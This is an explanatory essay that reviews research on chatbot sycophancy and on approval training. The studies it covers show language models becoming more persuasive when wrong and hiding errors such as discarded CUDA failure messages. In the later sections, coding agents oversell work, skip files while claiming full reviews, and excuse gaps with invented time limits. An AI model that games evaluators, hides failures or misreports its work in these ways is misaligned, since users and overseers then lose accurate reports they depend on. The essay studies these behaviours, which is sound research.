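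This account fits both experiments. Rehani's readers recognised agreement when they had to, but most of Bo's students did not recognise that the chatbot was agreeing with errors in a subject they were still learning. The account also fits the verdicts on political chatbots, since people who think their opinion is correct will see no bias in a chatbot that shares it.

People also hold flattery against a chatbot more than they do agreement. Across Rehani's two studies, readers who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and were less inclined to use it. Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust or willingness to use the chatbot. These are correlations, so readers who already distrusted a chatbot may have been quicker to call it a flatterer. But some of Bo's students said they did treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that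 an answer might be wrong, and one would have preferred a rude chatbot.

Flattery can warn users of bad advice only when the two occur together. In their third political experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested validation separately from a chatbot's choice of facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain. Removing the compliments would therefore leave much of the effect on people's attitudes.

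### Noticing without objecting

Some of the Reddit users liked the validation they had recognised, and experiments give an idea of how common this preference is. When Ibrahim's 500 participants chose among the three chatbots, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

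In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not for practical information. So these users valued validation for its own sake and did not mistake it for better advice.

Cheng and colleagues measured approval more directly. Across their three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher than that of the alternative, which told them they had behaved badly. In the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic chatbot again. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of condemnation. That is probably not the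 whole explanation, because in Ibrahim's study the sycophantic chatbot also beat a neutral one with the same instructions on tone.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, an "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53% and 55% on neutral exam questions, so the instructions hardly changed the model's knowledge.

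The versions diverged when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three proposals (stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the versions. People least liked the objective version, which had been the hardest to talk out of a correct answer. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26.

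This doesn't show that participants preferred wrong answers, because the proposals were matters of opinion with no errors to catch, and the researchers measured accuracy on different questions. The researchers also varied agreement and manner together, so the objective version may have seemed disrespectful because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two with their design.

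In the short run, the cause of lower ratings matters little to a company that relies on them, because they would count against the objective version either way. In the longer run the cause matters a good deal, because a developer can make a disagreement gentler without changing its substance.

### Evidence that users allow for sycophancy

The experiments so far suggest that people accept agreement too readily, but the largest test of whether this distorts their decisions suggests that it does not. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of thirty, which included investing money, forecasting earnings, working out a tax bill and deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger.

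Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a small or a substantial amount. In some tasks they then decided alone. In others they first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Participants did not know about these instructions.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, which was about typical of the 102 other models tested. If users took this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed expected that result.

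The two sides moved closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Their decisions differed by about 0.81 standard deviations, compared with about 1.03 without a chatbot. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. In tasks with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to favor their views and correct for it. Suppose a user is inclined to order a lot of stock, and a sycophantic chatbot recommends 150 units when its information supports 120. If he has learned to expect an exaggeration of 30, he subtracts it and arrives at 120. If a developer then makes the chatbot more sycophantic, so that it recommends 180, he still subtracts 30 and arrives at 150. On this account, sycophancy does little harm when users expect it and more when it increases unexpectedly.

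The results fit this pattern. With the more sycophantic chatbot, which raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, the two sides ended up about as far apart as if they had never consulted it. People who used AI at least weekly also moved closer together than those who used it less, as one would expect if users learn through practice how much to discount a chatbot's agreement.

However, the researchers did not measure how much slant people expected, and they describe their analysis of the causes as exploratory. The ordinary chatbot also supplied facts, correct figures and a fair number of opposing arguments, and a user could have learned from these without thinking about sycophancy.

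Users could also discount answers without noticing anything in a particular one. A shopper who takes 10% off every salesman's claim will do well on average and still be unable to say which claim is false. This may be why the results are compatible with those of Bo's students, half of whom described over-agreeable chatbots from everyday life. In both experiments, strong sycophancy also removed the benefit of advice. The students' programs ended up about where they started, and the opposing sides in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were about as far apart as if they had decided alone.

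Most of these tasks involved small sums and little emotion. The paper acknowledges that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, and cites the work on politics and personal conflicts as a sign of this. Its experiment is therefore good evidence about everyday choices, which it covers far more broadly than any of the others, but weaker evidence about politics and personal conflicts.

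Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. These results contradict the simple view that users always reward more sycophancy. Nobody asked participants whether they noticed the sycophancy, so it is unclear whether they did. They may have given the chatbot lower ratings because it was less informative, as it also gave fewer facts and was less likely to mention the right answer.

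These ratings are easier to reconcile with the earlier ones given what each team compared. People rated sycophantic chatbots higher than neutral, challenging or condemning ones, but not higher than ordinary ones. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in ratings between their ordinary version and either of the sycophantic ones. Approval may therefore rise with sycophancy up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then level off or dip slightly. This is a guess, because the teams used different tasks and scales, but it fits all of their results.

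If this is right, user ratings would give a developer no reason to reduce ordinary sycophancy, and only a weak warning when a new model is more sycophantic. A drop of 0.07 points is far too small for any single user to notice, although it showed up in an average over about 10,000 conversations. Other improvements to a model could also easily hide it. Conlon and Schwardmann ran half of their chats on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2, and participants rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful. A company that released a comparable but more sycophantic upgrade could therefore still see its usefulness ratings rise.

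## Wrong answers that look right

Users can see praise and agreement on the screen, but a wrong answer, such as Dana's neat but mistaken cash-flow table, may have no visible sign of error.

Many experiments bear on whether people miss errors like this. The best-known direct test of whether approval training makes the errors harder to notice dates from 2024, and critics have since found serious problems in it.

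### How approval can polish an error

Evaluators can only penalize the errors they notice. Suppose they approve of a chatbot's right answer to a hard accounting question 75% of the time, a tidy wrong answer 70% of the time, and a clumsy wrong answer, whose total doesn't match its own column, 20% of the time. Training on their approval will soon get rid of the clumsy answer, but it will only weakly favor the right answer over the tidy wrong one. If the chatbot can't work out the right answer, it can only gain approval by making its wrong answers tidier.

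Training on approval doesn't always make errors more convincing, because reward models also favour things that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of reward models and people on pairs of answers that isolated surface features such as length. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people if anything slightly disliked them. A chatbot that exploits this difference will write answers that many readers find padded. It becomes more convincing only by exploiting weaknesses that the reward model and the readers share.

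### Training against hurried judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach a model to do this. They chose two tasks with known answers, which let them count how often people accepted a wrong one. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. It had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

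The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small and far behind today's chatbots. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples, then trained them on automatic scores that stood in for human approval. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the score depended on the two simplest official tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

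Human judges then assessed answers from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten judges of the programs were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. All earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped applicants who were careless or inaccurate in practice rounds, so these judges were probably better than average.

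After training, the models were hardly more often correct, but the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accept as right, rose by more:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
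| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, judges who had the passage accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the reading task, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them slightly more. The change also wasn't due to a few gullible judges, since between 71% and 90% of all judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the training.

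The judges' comments help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched from one answer to the other. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, and its made-up evidence was more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

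Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge tried, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely more on testing. For one problem, only the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, even though it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier version's program passed 58.3%.

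As a control, the researchers trained models on correctness itself, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the official tests. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than it had with the approval-like rewards. Judges of the reading task often found the control model's explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. The control used only 160 of the original 250 questions, but it suggests that the approval-like rewards, rather than extra training in general, had made the errors more convincing.

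### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that when they tried to build on this work, the reading model they trained chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. The reward model received none of the story. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified roughly 87% of the examples as insufficient.

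The model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it anyway. Training could only make the argument sound better. This case is like the accounting example above, except that here the right answer wasn't available.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena choices. They gave both models the whole story, let the answering model reason before it replied, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than one detail of the set-up.

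The repair covers only part of the original experiment. The team didn't repeat the human judging, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were. They also didn't retrain the programming model, and the code had cut short about a third of that model's problems.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is partly right, because an evaluator who hasn't read the hotel's contract can't reward a chatbot for getting it right. But a developer would normally make sure that the chatbot had the contract, and a model that is missing most of its text is a poor guide to how a model with the full text would behave. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They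 doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid evaluators.

The two results are compatible. When a model can't find the right answer and its evaluators can't recognise it, training on approval makes the wrong answers more persuasive. When the right answer is within reach and the reward favours it, the same kind of training can make the model more accurate. The risk is then greatest for questions that are too hard for the model to answer and too hard for users to check. Better models shrink that group of questions, but people respond by giving them harder work. Neither team measured the effect in a current chatbot, so its present size is unknown.

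### An adviser that is always wrong

Perhaps users don't need to catch individual errors if they learn over time which chatbots to distrust. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments, using chatbots they had told to argue for wrong answers. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to persuasive errors, not whether training produces them.

In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The students knew only that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth it disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about.

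These students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students who got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, the adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row was about as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

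It is easy to change the mind of someone who is unsure, so the third experiment made the last question harder to win. The researchers picked the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, even if it had been right until then. Jones and colleagues assigned students at random to receive feedback or not:

| | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
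|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Without feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, the students learned to resist the bad adviser. Without it, they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one, and the ten-point gap between the two could easily be due to chance. Students who had watched an adviser be right four times usually gave up a correct answer when it was wrong the fifth time (top-left figure). Feedback protects people from a chatbot that is usually wrong, but it may make them more likely to accept the occasional error of one that is usually right, which is closer to the chatbots people use.

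Other students in the third experiment got a one-line hint stating the answer, without a conversation. Hints persuaded 17% of them overall, compared with 42% for conversations. Much of the wrong answers' persuasiveness therefore came from the chatbot's explanations.

In the fourth experiment, people recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, with feedback in both cases. They ended up choosing the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% correctly identified it as an AI.

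Repeated use alone does not expose a bad adviser. Trust started high and fell only with feedback, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow. Students without feedback had some sense of the problem. On a seven-point scale for how often the adviser said incorrect things, they rated the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, but they kept following both.

People who were more confident in their first answer were somewhat better at telling false corrections from true ones. When the researchers pooled the experiments, they estimated that people who were 90% sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false correction than a true one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point.

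Of the tactics the researchers identified in the AI's conversations, flattery, which some users treat as a warning, had the strongest link with successful persuasion. This was also true when it appeared in the adviser's first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

Even students who discovered that an adviser was bad couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken or that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers.

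All of this happened in a single sitting, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to catch it in a contradiction or see its advice fail, but the extra time helps only if it brings such evidence. Dana could ask for a hundred cash-flow tables, but if she never compared one with her bank balance, she would know no more about the chatbot's accuracy after the hundredth than after the first. And when advice is a credence good, the outcome may never show whether it was right.

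### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

People who realise they don't know something have a reason to look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. The experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. The model was probably guessing, so these experiments, too, concern unnoticed errors rather than gaming.

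In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with it. In a repeat that used prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without participants having to ask for it, and they responded "don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer.

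When no money depended on the result, people without the AI got 27.5% of the answers right and people with it got 9.2%. The wrong advice therefore replaced some correct answers, as well as giving answers to people who had none. Yet in the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

In three of the experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. This made people with the AI somewhat more careful. In the second of these experiments, they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and gave the right answer 16% of the time instead of 11%. Under the same payments, people without the AI declined 41% of the time.

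Marcoccia and colleagues used film trivia questions worth pennies, where much less is at stake than on a tax return. They acknowledge that they haven't tested AI advice that is usually right, which it would often be sensible to accept without checking. For detecting faults, though, the change in confidence matters as much as the wrong answers. Someone who knows they're unsure may consult another source and find the error, but someone who now feels fairly sure has no reason to check and sees nothing to complain about.

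### How much expertise helps

Many users are experts in something, so it is fair to object that experiments with students and trivia may understate how well users notice wrong answers. The strength of this objection depends on how much better experts are at catching errors and how often they check.

Laypeople can be very bad at spotting inaccurate medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared how participants judged answers from doctors and answers from an AI, which the researchers had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants couldn't tell which answers came from doctors, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

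People who know a field can still miss errors in it. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science to read plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. The researchers had found at least one flaw in every analysis. They warned participants each time that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

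Participants found some real flaws, including technical ones, but many were noticed by only one person, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten noticed this, though it requires no statistics. Most also failed to notice that an analysis of peaks in sales ignored holidays, which people in marketing know well. They were more likely to spot faulty logic than omissions.

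In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed people the AI's reasoning in separate steps, and eight of nine noticed the problem with the price. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that how a chatbot presents an error can matter as much as how hard the error is to understand.

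Experts who look for errors miss many too. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing errors also had little effect on the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

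The programmers who judged Wen's models had relevant experience, ten minutes per program and a bonus for being right, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the models' approval training and 48% after it. Of all these groups of judges, only Wen's faced errors from a model that researchers had trained on a stand-in for approval. The medical, marketing and teaching studies show more generally that people overlook errors.

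The difference between these figures doesn't measure the value of expertise, because the tasks and the errors were too different. A proper comparison would give bakers and accountants the same set of cash-flow tables. The accountants would probably do much better on a textbook mistake like Dana's, but the planted errors in the teaching assessments suggest that even experts can catch fewer errors when the task requires them to make a judgement.

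### When people check

The judges in all of these experiments were asked to assess the answers, whereas in ordinary use experts have to decide for themselves whether to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, matched to the population on characteristics such as age and income. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked its results at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did.

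These figures are probably too high, since people tend to overstate good habits. "At least sometimes" would also include someone who checks one answer in fifty. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the answer with another source. Others may have just reread it, which would not help Dana, because her table is internally consistent.

People's reasons are more informative than the totals. Some checked because the work was for a client, because their employer required it, or because a mistake would embarrass them. This is encouraging for professional work, where experts are most likely to use their expertise. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant, because they trusted the AI, or because checking would take up the time they were trying to save. This last reason applies especially to an accountant who could write the table herself, since she may be using the chatbot only to save time.

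Some respondents checked the answers at first, then stopped as they came to trust them. This was reasonable if their checks were thorough, but if the checks showed only that the answers looked right, the respondents had learned as little as Jones's students did without feedback.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. One person wrote that they might not double-check on subjects they knew well enough to judge the answer themselves. This is an efficient way to catch glaring mistakes, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it could lead people to skip checking when an answer's only errors are subtle. Approval training could make this worse if it removes mismatched totals and contradictions, which would have made an expert look more closely, but leaves the underlying mistake.

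Suppose an accountant checks half of the tables a chatbot makes for her and catches 44% of the faulty ones she checks, the same rate as the experts on teaching. She will find 22% of all the faulty tables and pass the rest on. Even at a much lower rate, millions of users would find many errors. But each accountant who finds one will probably take it for an ordinary bookkeeping mistake, correct it and carry on.

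## Missing caveats and overstated work

An accountant who rereads Dana's cash-flow table can find the mistake in it. The review of her plan also never mentions the hotel's right to cancel, and that omission is harder to notice because every sentence and sum in the review could be correct without it. A reader has to know what a good review would include and then see that it's missing.

A missing point matters only if it would have changed what the reader did, so noticing it takes knowledge of both the subject and the reader's situation. Checking the text line by line doesn't help much. The man on warfarin could confirm that rest, ice and ibuprofen all relieve a sore knee, and the advice would still be dangerous for him. He also can't treat every omission as a fault, because any answer leaves out almost everything, usually for good reason. A warning about warfarin would be clutter for most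 people with sore knees.

The same problem occurs when an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, reports on its own work. An agent may edit dozens of files and run hundreds of commands. The user reads the report but rarely watches the work, so she may never learn that the agent skipped a step.

### How hiding a failure earns approval

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an AI when evaluators see only part of what it did. The AI knows everything that happened. The evaluator sees a record, such as a log, and has to guess the rest. If two different histories leave the same record, she can only give them the same score:

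score of a record = sum, over the histories that could have produced it, of (her probability for that history × its true value)

Training then favours whatever produces high-scoring records, even if the true value is low.

In the paper's main example, an AI installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for calculations. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the AI can add a short command that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI stopped after installing the drivers, which is harmless, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

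Lang and colleagues value the drivers alone at 1, both installations at 11 and a visible failure at −4. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one by a penalty they leave unspecified. Suppose the penalty is 1, making a hidden failure worth −5, and the installation works 60% of the time. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees no message thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI hid a failure. She scores the log without a message at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, compared with −4 for a log that shows the error.

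| | AI leaves errors in the log | AI discards errors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's score if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| Evaluator's score if it fails | −4 | −0.2 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −5 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Average true value | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Discarding errors raises the AI's average score from 5.0 to 6.5 but makes the result worse for the user. Even a suspicious evaluator can reward this. Hiding errors scores higher than honesty whenever her suspicion is below 5 / (5 + penalty), so with a penalty of 1 she would have to be more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure before honesty scored higher. In simulations of this example, the AI's behaviour changed at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

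Another of their examples shows how an AI can learn to skip work. The AI has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on that normally installs without leaving a message. The log is therefore silent whether NumPy installs successfully or the AI never tries to install it. In the example, Python alone is worth 1, both are worth 6 and a visible failure is worth 0. An evaluator who is 70% confident that a silent log means NumPy was installed will score that log at 4.5, so an AI that always skips NumPy scores 4.5 every time. If attempts succeed 80% of the time, an AI that tries scores only 3.6 on average, although trying is truly worth 4.8 on average and skipping is worth 1.

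The AI could also print a long log to prove that it had succeeded. If evaluators dislike long logs but distrust silence, training may favour printing the log even when it wastes their time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they use the term "deceptive inflation" for making results look better than they are. They prove that if the same events always leave the same record, an AI that is optimal under RLHF but not actually optimal must do at least one of the two.

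Advice without a warning looks the same whether the chatbot had nothing to warn about or left something out. If evaluators take a missing warning as good news and mark down warnings as fussy, the chatbot will get higher ratings by leaving them out.

The mathematics establishes the incentive but gives little evidence of how strong it is in a real chatbot. It assumes unlimited data and evaluators who score consistently but don't know how the AI usually behaves. If an evaluator knew exactly how often this AI hid its failures, they would score logs that show no failures correctly on average, and hiding failures would no longer help the AI. Developers can also let evaluators see more of the record, though reading thousands of lines takes time.

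### Warnings and limits that disappear

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbots say they aren't doctors. They put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

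The trend is less smooth than these averages suggest. Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer 57.2% of the time. For questions about medical images, the reported average fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with the reported figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year, which gave disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers depending on the type of image.

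Their definition of a disclaimer excluded advice to see a doctor, so a model that sent every patient to one could still score zero. More importantly, "I am not a doctor" isn't the caveat that the man on warfarin needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, so disclaimers on questions like his were already too rare to decline much. Some of the decline may be reasonable, since the models that read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues still consider it dangerous, because even an accurate model can be wrong and people may mistake its fluent answers for a doctor's advice.

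Researchers can measure omissions more directly in summaries, because they can compare each summary with its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a summary might change "the drug reduced pain in 60% of the patients" to "the drug reduces pain", or turn a finding into a recommendation.

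Between 26% and 73% of summaries by ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek went further than the original, depending on the model and the instructions. For Claude models, at most 20% did. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the AI summaries would have.

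Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy didn't reduce broad generalisations in its summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked for summaries, 65 contained one, and when it was told to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did.

This measure is strict because it counts even a change from past to present tense, which is often harmless, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models are also at least a year and a half old. But readers would struggle to notice even the harmful cases, because a sentence without its limits is shorter and clearer than the original. They could find the missing limit by reading the article, but most people ask for a summary so they don't have to.

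Nobody has shown that approval training caused either change. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the loss of disclaimers to particular design decisions, because companies don't publish how these safety features work. Scientists and journalists also overgeneralise, so models may have learned the habit from ordinary text. Overgeneralising also depends partly on how a model is run. When Peters and Chin-Yee turned off most of the randomness in its choice of words, the odds of a broad generalisation fell by 76%.

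*Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes the broadest case against approval training. It argues that RLHF can make models indifferent to the truth, which encourages sycophancy, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Approval training is therefore a plausible cause of missing caveats.

### Work that looks finished

More recent evidence about omissions comes mostly from agents. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look successful whether or not it is.

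When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the results of a published paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. These were usually the harder parts, where nobody could easily see whether it had finished. Its reports seemed thorough because they tended to list everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, but they left out what it had skipped.

Another time, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found the problem only when he tried to use the machines.

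He also had other AIs review the work, and the write-ups sometimes persuaded them too. Occasionally a reviewer accepted work that involved cheating even though its instructions described that exact kind of cheating. When a reviewer objected, the agent often made excuses, such as citing time limits that didn't exist.

Greenblatt guesses that the cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If graders can't see that a part is missing, but can see when an attempt at it fails, training will reward skipping it, as in the NumPy example. He attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training, and doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan.

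His account is one expert's experience with two models from one company. He often gives AIs very difficult tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when people closely supervise ordinary programming. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much of the trouble came from misplaced motives and how much from lack of ability.

The problem extends beyond his projects to ordinary programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Such a claim needn't be deliberate or important. For example, one agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of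 fourteen.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested Greenblatt's idea more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running twelve recent models to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers planted defects in the files and instructed the agents to explain what their review had covered. An agent got credit for opening a file if it saw even one line unique to that file.

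In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened:

| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In 55% of all runs, the report gave no sign that files had been left unopened. Models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 66% of its incomplete reviews and claimed a full review in 10%. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 2% and 74%.

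Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their rates to all work by agents, but their results confirm one part of Greenblatt's account in newer models from several companies.

### Developers' own measurements

Anthropic's figures are much more favourable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the tester gives the model the record of a coding session and asks for a summary. The record contains failures a user would probably miss, such as features that nobody built. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems only 3.7% of the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, the company also said that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment.

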